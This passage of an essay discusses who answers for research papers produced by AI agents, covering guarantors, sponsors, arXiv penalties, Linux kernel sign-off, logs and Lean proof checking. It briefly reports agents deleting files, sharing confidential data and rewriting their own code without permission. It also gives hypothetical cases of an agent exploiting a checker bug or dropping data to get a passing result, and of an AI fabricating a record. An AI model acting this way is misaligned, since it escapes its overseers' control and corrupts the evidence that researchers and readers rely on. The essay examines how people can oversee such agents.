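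The scheme also allows someone to join after the research is over to write it up or guarantee it. The cardiologist could be guarantor and spokesperson without pretending she did the analysis. The role of writer fits her paper less well, because Habgood-Coote expects writers to believe what they write and to know it is true, which assumes that whoever produces the text has beliefs about it. She could adopt the agent's draft as her own statement, or leave the role empty. Habgood-Coote allows even the guarantor's role to be left empty when nobody can vouch for a radically collaborative paper. This would at least warn readers, but a medical journal would be unwise to publish a drug trial without a guarantor.

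He suggests giving guarantors plenty of credit so that they have a reason to check carefully. This might work for a laboratory that publishes six papers a year, but it could have the opposite effect with an agent that can write six in a weekend, because the quickest way to earn credit would be to sign as many papers as possible.

### Submission, not composition

Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, and some authors now send it two or three full-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of subjects. Some acknowledge that AI drafted the text, some don't, and some probably acknowledge only part of it. He thinks editors should stop trying to find out whether AI was used. Light editing can fool the software that claims to detect AI-generated text. It also wrongly flags people who write in a second language, and nobody can verify what authors say about their own methods. Reviewers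 don't need to know either. Journals often hide authors' names from them because the names have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

In Schuklenk's view, a journal needs an identifiable person whom others can sanction. This guarantor vouches that the claims are accurate and the cited sources genuine, and accepts professional consequences if they are not. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved a manuscript can do this, no matter who or what wrote it, because accountability comes with submitting a paper rather than writing it. He leaves the question of who deserves credit to funders and hiring committees.

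A false guarantee is easier to expose than a false claim of authorship, even though editors can't see whether a guarantor has checked a paper any more than they can see who wrote it. If a paper cites an article that doesn't exist, any reader can show this years later, whereas a false claim to have written every sentence may never come to light. The advantage is smaller for errors that don't show in the paper, such as a line of code that drops patients from the analysis.

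Luciano Floridi takes a similar view in *AI and the future of publishing: not detection, but answerability* (2026). According to Resnik and colleagues' summary, he argues that journals should ask who is responsible for a text, not who or what produced it, because nobody can reliably distinguish human from AI-generated text. His approach would let journals list an AI system as an author, as long as humans remained answerable for the research.

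Detection can also do harm when it fails. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites Hu's warning about a "style tax" on researchers who simplify their grammar and flatten their prose so that nobody mistakes it for a machine's. Hu would prefer evidence of how people worked, such as documented workflows, to a score for the finished text. Such evidence is also better for a guarantor, since a record of the work might show that somebody checked it.

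Resnik and colleagues concede that authorship rules are hard to police, but argue that this was already true before chatbots. Editors could not tell whether a clinical investigator, a graduate student or a paid technical writer had written a manuscript, and ghostwriting was still unacceptable. Resnik and colleagues regard authorship requirements as ethical standards, not legally enforceable rules.

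They are right that a rule can bind people even if nobody can enforce it, as a promise between friends does. But this doesn't show that editors should spend their time on enforcement. Schuklenk could agree that it is wrong to claim an agent's work as one's own and still think that editors should spend that time checking references.

### The sponsorship model

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, ask what journals should do with papers that people openly credit to an AI system. They are philosophers, and they write about philosophy journals, whose main purpose they take to be spreading excellent philosophy. They imagine a man called Bob who writes an excellent paper in his sleep and explains this in his cover letter. They expect most people to agree that the journal should publish it, and they see no reason to treat an excellent paper by an AI system differently. But they would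 require at least one human to sponsor it. The process would work like this:

1. Laura and Bill, two logicians, think that a problem in logic has received too little attention. They prompt an AI system to survey and categorise the literature in an original way.
2. They review the manuscript and check its citations as they would for a paper of their own.
3. If they think it is excellent, they submit it openly as an AI submission and vouch for its quality.
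4. The editors consult reviewers and make a decision in the usual way.
5. If the journal accepts the paper, the byline could read "Bard via Laura and Bill". (Bard was the earlier name of Google's chatbot Gemini.)

Eva and colleagues aren't committed to that byline, and would be happy for journals to call the AI system something other than an author. But the byline tells readers both what produced the paper and whom to ask about it. The two mathematicians who took responsibility for communicating Claude's result on the Riemann zeta function had a similar role, though their names were in a footnote.

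To keep journals from drowning in submissions, they suggest four possible limits:

- A journal reviews only a certain number of AI submissions a year.
- A philosopher may sponsor only one AI submission a year.
- Every AI submission needs at least three sponsors.
- Anyone who sponsors a paper at a journal may not submit their own work there for a year.

A journal could easily enforce its own quota, but would have to turn away good papers once the quota was full. Limiting each philosopher to one paper a year would require journals to share their records, because otherwise a sponsor could send a different paper to each journal. Three sponsors might check a paper more thoroughly than one, or each might assume that the other two had checked it. The last limit is the most interesting because sponsors would have to give up something of value, which suggests that they believe in the paper. However,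 it would not deter someone with no work of their own to submit.

These limits apply only to people who admit that an AI system wrote the paper. A philosopher who puts only her own name on it avoids the limits and gets all the credit. Eva and colleagues think a skilled sponsor may deserve some credit too, and the sponsorship model probably depends on hiring committees agreeing with them.

If a sponsored paper turns out to be bad, Eva and colleagues would hold the sponsor mainly accountable, because the sponsor chose to submit it. The editors would share the responsibility. Editors have been blamed for publishing a paper before. In 2017 the editorial team of the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* apologised after wide criticism of an article on transracialism, which critics called demeaning to transgender people and Black people. Reviewers cannot know every source that an AI system might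 misreport or invent, so Eva and colleagues want a sponsor to share the work of checking.

They add that journals can manage without accountable authors anyway, since some publish work under pseudonyms. This is more convincing in philosophy than in medicine. A reader can test a pseudonymous argument because all of it is on the page, but nobody can test a drug trial that way. Similarly, a sponsor can check most of a philosophy paper by reading it carefully and looking up its references. The cardiologist would also need the data, the code and the agent's logs, because Luo and colleagues found that faults in an agent's research often don't show in the finished paper.

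### What happens when a guarantee is false

People have little reason to be careful with a guarantee if nothing happens when it proves false. On 14 May 2026 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced that the preprint server arXiv would ban authors for one year if they failed to check what a large language model produced for them. After the ban, arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. According to 404 Media, the penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" of the failure. Dietterich's examples include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments.

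One offence is enough for the penalty, but a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the second part of the penalty more leniently to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. In some cases, depending on the offence, arXiv then asks for peer-reviewed work and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

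arXiv penalizes people for failing to check their work, and the penalty is not aimed at those who use AI carefully. This fits Schuklenk's and Floridi's view. arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, but it does not suspend anyone merely because the software classifies the text as machine-written.

The rule is harder to defend for papers with many authors. arXiv typically holds all of them jointly responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. In ScienceAlert (2026), Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, argues that it is harsh to ban dozens of people because one of them included an invented reference. He also points out that nobody gets banned for promoting discredited theories or relying on poor evidence. CERN Courier reports that for a team of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify and punish the member responsible. That doesn't solve the problem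 for a paper with twelve authors, eleven of whom trusted a colleague. If such papers named a guarantor, arXiv could suspend only the guarantor and the person who added the reference.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). More seriously, the ban catches only careless authors. Kovanovic notes that AI systems can already check whether every reference in a list is real. An author who runs such a check removes the evidence that arXiv looks for, but may still leave the analysis unchecked.

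A finding of research misconduct is a more serious threat, since a researcher can lose grants or a job over it. Under the US federal policy, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and recklessness is enough for a finding. Resnik and colleagues would count failing to review an agent's output as reckless.

Lawyers usually call people reckless if they know of a risk and ignore it, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. A scientist who knows that agents sometimes invent data, and submits an agent's paper unread, is reckless. One who reads the paper and runs the code but misses an error is at most negligent. A scientist who reads the paper closely but never opens the code is harder to classify. The answer may change as people publish more about agents' false reports, because it becomes less believable that a scientist didn't know of the risk.

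Resnik and Hosseini have also argued, in a separate paper, that invented citations may amount to misconduct when the citations function as data. For example, if a review counts how many studies found that a drug works, an agent that invents five of those studies has in effect fabricated five data points. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study is embarrassing, but the results don't depend on it.

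### Duties before and after signing

Schuklenk's guarantor could do all the necessary work after the agent has finished. Resnik and colleagues assign human authors three duties, and the first, oversight, begins long before the agent finishes.

They warn that people in complex organisations such as hospitals and factories tend to shift responsibility onto someone or something else, and that scientists may do the same with agents. Agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and rewritten their own code without permission. Scientists should therefore give agents clear directions and stay involved throughout the project. In her study, the cardiologist would have needed to check the agent's choice of trials before it ran the analysis. If she sees only the final draft, she may never learn that the agent first tried several other combinations and got weaker results.

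Their second duty is disclosure. Resnik and colleagues want scientists to report substantial and deliberate uses of AI, including what the agent did and the system's name, version and training data. Few scientists can describe a commercial model's training data, because developers seldom publish the details. The disclosure should be prominent, in plain language and in the methods section, with further details in an appendix if necessary. A remark that the authors followed the journal's recommendations is not enough. Disclosure lets readers assign credit fairly and reproduce the work, and it gives investigators a record to start from if something goes wrong. An investigator looking for the missing patients needs to know which system wrote the code, although Schuklenk sees little use in asking how a text came about.

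The third duty is to answer for the paper after publication. This depends heavily on the other two, because a guarantor who did not oversee the agent and kept no record of what it did can promise to answer questions but may have nothing useful to say.

### Signing off code for Linux

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have had to solve a similar problem. Thousands of people submit changes, and maintainers decide which to accept. Submitters add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make that certification. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI system generated and take full responsibility for it.

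A companion page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand and "be able to defend everything" they submit. If they submit work they can't understand or defend, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review.

The developers also tried labelling AI-assisted code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy published with Linux 7.0 called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag if AI had helped them. In July, developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was sure what the information was for. Pinchart (2026), replying on the developers' mailing list, pointed out that other kernel guidelines still called for people to disclose such tools.

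By October the case against the tag was stronger. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes had the tag, although developers believed AI use was far more common. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others deliberately ignored it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. The current page on AI assistants no longer mentions the tag, but the rule about human sign-off remains.

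The kernel developers thus gave up on a label they could not trust and kept a named human responsible for every change, much as Schuklenk recommends for journals. Their system also has a check that journals lack, because a maintainer who doubts that a contributor understands the code can ask for an explanation before accepting it. An editor could likewise ask the guarantor a few questions about the analysis before publication. If someone had asked the cardiologist how the agent handled patients whose weight was missing from the records, she would have had to find out.

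The kernel's instructions for fixing bugs with AI also require a report to state explicitly when nobody could build or test a fix. A guarantor could similarly state that she reran the main analysis but did not check how the twelve trials had recorded deaths. Readers would have more reason to believe this narrower promise.

### Fifty papers a month

All these proposals assume that the person who signs has time to check the work. Suppose a pharmacologist has an agent that writes 50 papers a month, and that checking one properly takes eight hours, which includes rerunning the analysis, reading the code that selects the data and looking up the references. Checking all 50 would take 400 hours, but a full-time month has about 160 working hours, so he can check 20 papers if he does nothing else. If he signs all 50, he has signed at least 30 without checking them properly.

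Suppose also that one in ten of the agent's papers contains a serious error, and that a proper check catches 80% of these errors. The table shows the average value of his signature if he signs every paper in which he finds no error.

| What he does in a month | Papers signed | Faulty papers signed | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs all 50 without checking | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Checks 20 and signs the other 30 unchecked | 48.4 | 3.4 | 7% |
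| Checks 20 and signs no others | 18.4 | 0.4 | 2% |

If he signs only the papers he has checked, the risk of a serious error in a signed paper is about 2%, down from 10%. If he also signs papers he hasn't checked, the risk falls only to 7%, and readers can't tell whether he checked the one they are reading. He has time to check only 20 papers, so his signature starts to lose its value when he signs a 21st.

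A reader who sees one paper can't know that its guarantor signed 49 others that month. Journals could find out if they kept a shared count of the papers each guarantor had signed. The count would expose people who had signed more papers than they could have checked, though it would not prove that someone who signed only two had checked either of them. At eight hours per paper, the authors who send *Bioethics* two or three manuscripts a week would need 16 to 24 hours a week for checking, which is possible but would leave little time for teaching.

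The pharmacologist might save time by having a second agent check the first. The statistics editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* agreed that confirmation from a second automated system does not prove a result correct. The second agent could still help him decide where to look, which might reduce the eight hours to five. He could then check 32 papers a month, which would leave him 18 short.

An arXiv ban would hurt him more than it would hurt an occasional author, because a single invented reference could stop all fifty papers a month. He therefore has a strong reason to check references but not to read the code, since errors in code are much less likely to provide the incontrovertible evidence that arXiv requires.

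Suppose one of the papers he signed turns out to be wrong, and he says he could not have found the error. If he spent the full eight hours on the paper and the error was one of the 20% that such a check misses, he did all that anyone could reasonably ask and doesn't deserve blame, though he must still correct the paper because he promised to. If he never opened the code because he had 49 other papers to sign, he is to blame for signing more papers than he could check. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though he couldn't avoid the crash once he was asleep.

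The excuse is stronger if someone else decided how many papers the guarantor had to sign. A laboratory might hire a young researcher to sign fifty papers a month and threaten to fire her if she refuses. She could not have checked them all, and she did not choose the number. She would be a guarantor in Schuklenk's sense, since others can identify and sanction her, but punishing her alone would let the laboratory hire a replacement and continue. Most of the blame belongs to the head of the laboratory, whose name may not be on any of the papers.

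## Institutions, records and machine checking as substitutes

One way to deal with the laboratory that fires people who won't sign is to make the laboratory itself answer for the papers. An organisation can keep the same address for decades. The head of the drug trial had moved away by the time the editor wrote to her, but her old university was still there. An organisation can also order its employees to hand over their files, and it usually has more money than any of them.

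### Group names on the byline

Medical journals let organisations appear on bylines, and a large trial may publish under a group name, with or without its members' names. The ICMJE still requires the corresponding author to identify which members are authors, and each author must meet all four criteria and fill in a disclosure form. The committee also expects authors to have "full confidence in the accuracy and integrity" of their co-authors' work. The other members can be collaborators, whom MEDLINE, an index of medical literature, records separately if the paper makes clear who is which. A trial run by 300 doctors might have 12 authors and 288 collaborators.

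A group name would not help the cardiologist whose agent did the research. She could publish as the Over-75s Study Group, but if she and the agent are its only members, the group has no authors, because she contributed too little and the agent can't be accountable.

Habgood-Coote goes further and suggests holding a particle physics collaboration accountable as a body. That could work at CERN, where thousands of members together understand the detectors and the analysis. The cardiologist's university may not employ anyone who has looked at her agent's code. It could accept the blame for her paper, but it could not explain the missing patients until it had paid someone to investigate.

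### Who pays and who corrects

The cost of investigating papers depends on how many there are. Suppose readers raise a serious question about one in 50 papers by agents, and a statistician needs 40 hours to answer it from the code and logs. That averages 48 minutes per paper, which any university could afford for the cardiologist. The pharmacologist who signs 50 papers a month would cause about one investigation a month, which would take a quarter of a statistician's working time. His university benefits from his long list of publications, so it seems fair that it should pay for the investigations too. It would then have a reason to ask him to submit fewer papers.

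Compensating patients could cost far more. Resnik and colleagues think that a scientist whose agent fabricates data may be legally liable, depending on the law and the circumstances. Few scientists could afford to compensate thousands of people, but a university or its insurer might be able to.

Paying for an investigation does not give a university the right to change the paper. An editor may hesitate to retract a study at an administrator's request if the author objects or doesn't reply. Journals could avoid this by asking at submission who may act for the paper if its guarantor dies or stops responding.

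A university also has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own scientists. If it finds that a trial was unsound, it may have to explain this to the funder, which gives it some reason to find that little went wrong. The conflict is worse when a laboratory investigates itself, because the person in charge of the investigation may have set the number of papers the laboratory was expected to produce. For a serious complaint, an outside expert chosen by the journal would be more credible, though probably slower.

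### When an AI developer answers

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics papers produced by one of its models within a day of releasing them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and released the papers with procedures for revising and citing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

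OpenAI quickly traced the mistake into the dependent papers and withdrew all three without needing a dozen co-authors to agree. What the company lost is harder to tell, because it still had 719 papers left, whereas a mathematician who withdrew three papers in a day would worry about her reputation.

Outsiders also depend on the company for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers came from a model OpenAI had not released. Other people can read the arguments, but they can't rerun the model to see whether it repeats a mistake. This does little harm in mathematics, because the argument is on the page. If a developer published drug studies in the same way, readers would have to trust the developer about much more.

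OpenAI chose to publish those papers. The developer of the cardiologist's agent had no say in whether she published hers, and may not know her study exists. The developer did not choose the question and cannot judge whether the twelve trials were similar enough to combine. If developers had to answer for every study their customers ran, they would have to read them all or forbid medical research. On Resnik and colleagues' view, the agent is a tool and its user is responsible for the study.

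But people who make tools are normally accountable for defects. The cardiologist's agent left out the patients whose weight was missing. If it makes a similar error in one study out of 200, a doctor who runs three studies a year may never see it. In 10,000 studies there would be about 50 cases, and the developer is better placed than any customer to notice the pattern. The developer should therefore be accountable for looking for such faults, warning its customers and repairing the agent, while the cardiologist remains accountable for her paper. If the developer knew about the fault and didn't warn customers, it would deserve most of the blame for the omitted patients, although the cardiologist would still have to publish the correction.

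Developers can find these patterns only if they hear about the cases. Resnik and colleagues want researchers to help monitor agents and to tell their colleagues or the public when one misbehaves, as long as this doesn't breach confidentiality. That exception will often matter in medicine, where a log of the agent's actions may contain patient details.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

Answering for the cardiologist's paper will be much easier if somebody kept the prompts, the data, the code and the logs. The prompts show what she asked for. If she had told the agent to find a benefit in people over 75, a slanted analysis would be partly her doing. Another statistician can use the data and the code to repeat the analysis and see which line removed the patients.

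The code will not show why the agent added the line, but the log may. Suppose the log shows that the agent tried to analyse all the patients, and the program stopped because some patients' weights were missing. The agent then added the line that dropped those patients, and the program ran. An investigator would conclude that the agent was getting rid of an error message. If the first analysis had instead finished with a disappointing result, and the agent had then added the line and got a better one, the investigator would suspect selective reporting, even though the final code would be the same.

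Keeping the exact version of the model also lets an investigator give it the same task a hundred times and count how often it drops the patients. If it drops them in 30 runs, the developer has a defect to repair. Even if it never drops them again, the original log is still good evidence that it did once, because these systems involve some randomness and may act differently each time.

Logs are useful only if nobody has tampered with them. Some agents have deleted files, so the software around the agent should write the log where neither the agent nor the cardiologist can edit it. Resnik and colleagues point out that a documented record supports due process, so the log also protects her if she is accused of inventing data.

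### Documenting work in philosophy

Loi (2025) argues that readers of ethics papers need to know how the papers were made. The argument appears in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, a paper mainly about what authors should document. Some philosophers doubt that anyone needs to know how an argument came about, because a sound argument is sound whoever or whatever produced it, and philosophers have no patient data to omit from a table. Loi responds that ethicists disagree about what they are doing, and that two groups need this information. Some deny that there are moral facts for an argument to get right, so for them it matters how people form and test their commitments. Others, in a tradition that goes back to Socrates, think philosophy has to be the philosopher's own self-examination.

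Loi accepts that judging the argument on the page may be enough for simple applied ethics. That exception probably covers much of what ethics journals publish. A reader can decide whether an argument against selling kidneys works without knowing much about its author.

For the remaining papers, Loi proposes a record in five parts:

- a short declaration of which AI models the author used and how
- a guide to the archive
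- the author's case that the record is adequate
- documentation of the writing process
- development records

Reviewers would judge the paper as usual. A separate assessment would cover whether the archive shows what the human contributed and how the work developed, and whether it gives reason to believe that the author understood and endorsed the result. The last point matters most for accountability, because an author who caught and corrected the model's mistakes can probably defend the paper.

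Loi followed this procedure for the paper itself. AI models drafted passages, Loi accepted or overrode them, and an archive records which draft went into which revision. However, the models also drafted the archive, under Loi's direction. Loi says the archive shows only that such documentation is feasible, and leaves others to decide whether it is adequate.

Loi also recognises that an AI system could fabricate a record, including a believable number of corrections that no human made. Loi responds that readers look for different things in an archive, so no single forgery would satisfy them all, but admits that this defence would fail if one idea of authorship came to dominate hiring and promotion. It seems weak anyway, since a forger could include something for every kind of reader. A dated record made on the AI company's servers while the author was working would be harder to fake.

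A brief disclosure statement is easier to write but leaves more room for evasion. Loi explains how honest authors come to understate their use of AI. They may count only the later drafts, or compare themselves with somebody who accepts whatever ChatGPT produces. The temptation to understate is greatest for their most important papers, where a reputation for relying on AI would hurt them most. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* now requires authors to declare no use, limited use of a specified kind, or substantial use. These fixed options make it harder to be vague, but a declaration of substantial use would not help anyone find the cardiologist's missing patients.

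### Serial numbers for agents

The records of one study cannot show whether the agent makes the same mistake elsewhere. The tracking number that Resnik and colleagues propose would help people find out. They see it as ordinary quality control, like laboratory checks on chromatographs and DNA sequencers, and they stress that having a number would not make an agent an author.

Agents keep changing, so it is hard to decide when one needs a new number. Suppose 12 of the 400 papers under one agent's number contain the same error, a rate of 3%. If the developer updated the agent after the first 100 papers, the rate may have been 10% before the update (10 of 100) and under 1% after it (2 of 300). The 3% figure would then be too low for the old version and too high for the new one. But if every small update brought a new number, most numbers would cover too few papers for anyone to see a pattern.

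Laboratories solve this problem for microscopes with a logbook. A microscope keeps its serial number when a technician replaces the detector, and the logbook records the date of the repair. An agent could keep one permanent number, and each paper could also state the agent's version, the date, and the tools and instructions it had. But the number would only help people count errors already found.

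### Checking the Riemann proof

Mathematicians can sometimes use a computer to find the errors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof.

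A day after Levent Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had to settle four questions:

1. Does the formal statement express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors?
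3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

The second question took a lot of computing but little judgement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent made by the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The agent only operated checking programs that other people could run themselves. Its link to the company would be a concern if it had judged the proof. Dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

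Lean's own kernel was not enough to check Alpöge's proof, because the kernel is software and may contain bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages. They worked on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes.

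### Why people had to check the statement

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that if n is 3 or more, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but allow the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

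Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the statement covered only cases in which a, b and c are the same positive number. Since aⁿ + aⁿ is twice aⁿ, it can never equal aⁿ, and the proof would take one line. Lean would correctly accept it, but it would prove almost nothing of Fermat's Last Theorem.

There was little danger of this for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it, from a project that Loeffler and Stoll had described the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts had examined the statement carefully, and nobody could have tailored it to a proof that didn't yet exist. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

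The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof. To understand the formal statement, a person would need to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is some evidence, since a garbled statement would often be false and so impossible to prove, but it is much weaker than the evidence Mathlib's experts gave for the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

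The Lean and Mathlib communities acted much like a guarantor when they declared full confidence in a proof whose ideas they still hoped mathematicians would explain. With machine checking, people can vouch for every step of a proof if they understand the statement being proved and have good reason to trust the checkers. For proofs, this removes the usual objection to reading the ICMJE's fourth criterion as a duty to vouch for the work, namely that nobody can honestly guarantee what they don't understand.

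### What the checkers leave untouched

Vouching for a proof is different from explaining it. A reader can look up any step of Alpöge's proof, but a list of millions of correct steps does little to explain why the proof works.

A proof checker also cannot determine who deserves credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* includes the principle that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. Lean can do much of the work of ensuring correctness, but it would accept a proof copied line by line from a rival. It also cannot detect whether a result was already in print, as some of AI's supposed discoveries have been. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases, and people will have to judge whether it has provided them.

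Someone must also compare the code with the paper that describes it. One of OpenAI's 722 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. He calls the corollary an impressive result in itself, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the whole paper. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that all of its results had been checked.

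The Leiden declaration also says that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary equipment to understand a mathematical argument. Very long formal proofs make it somewhat harder to meet the similar ideal that anyone can check an argument. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. His check was independent, but he needed the company's help to do it.

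### Why this doesn't work for a drug trial

Although a simple program could have caught the mismatch in the original drug trial, no program can confirm that the data describe the patients accurately.

A formal proof contains everything its conclusion depends on, apart from a few axioms, but a clinical trial's conclusion also depends on what happened in the clinic. Suppose the nurses in a trial of a blood pressure drug used one cuff for the treated patients and another for the control group, and by the final visit the first cuff read four points too low. The drug would appear to beat the control by four points even if it did nothing. A statistician could write the entire analysis in Lean and prove every average correct, and the conclusion would still be wrong.

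A second measurement with different equipment is the closest equivalent to a second proof checker. Resnik and colleagues expect detailed plans for overseeing agents to include equipment audits, which might reveal the bad cuff if the clinic still has it. Repeating the trial would be more convincing but could take years, while nanoda's check took less than half an hour.

Automation may help a little. In "self-driving laboratories", robots handle the materials and instruments can record each reading directly, which prevents copying errors and makes results harder to invent. Somebody still has to calibrate the instruments and take responsibility for the calibration.

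### Dividing up the tasks

These arrangements can help with the cardiologist's paper. Her university could keep a permanent address and the agent's logs, and pay a statistician to read them. The developer could tell her that other customers had lost patients from their data in the same way. A program could confirm the new figures. But someone has to recognise that a study of people over 75 particularly needs to include patients who were too ill to stand on the scales, and then decide whether the conclusion still holds. That requires medical understanding and authority over the paper, so it remains a job for the cardiologist or a colleague who has studied the analysis.

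The table shows which of the six tasks each arrangement can perform.

| Arrangement | Receive the query | Explain the result | Trace the evidence | Decide on a correction | Make the correction | Bear consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Yes | As far as they checked the work | If they have the logs, data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor | Yes | Most of a philosophy paper, less of a trial | If they kept the records | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to their reputation |
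| University or laboratory | Yes, for decades | Only through people who have studied the work | Yes, if it holds the records | Yes, with expert advice, but it may favour itself | If the journal lets it act for the paper | Yes, including compensation |
| Developer, for its own papers | Yes | Through its staff, perhaps with the model's help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a few errors may cost it little |
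| Developer, for a customer's study | Only about faults in the agent | How the agent works, but not whether the study makes sense | If it has the logs | No | It can repair the agent but not the paper | For defects in the agent |
| Group author | Yes, through the corresponding author | Each member for their own part | Yes, if members kept the records | Yes, through its named authors | Yes | Yes, through its members |
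| Prompts, logs, data and code | No | What happened, but not whether it was justified | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tracking number for the agent | No | No | Only by showing repeated errors | No | No | No |
| Machine-checked proof | No | No | Yes, every step of the proof | Only whether the proof is valid | No | No |
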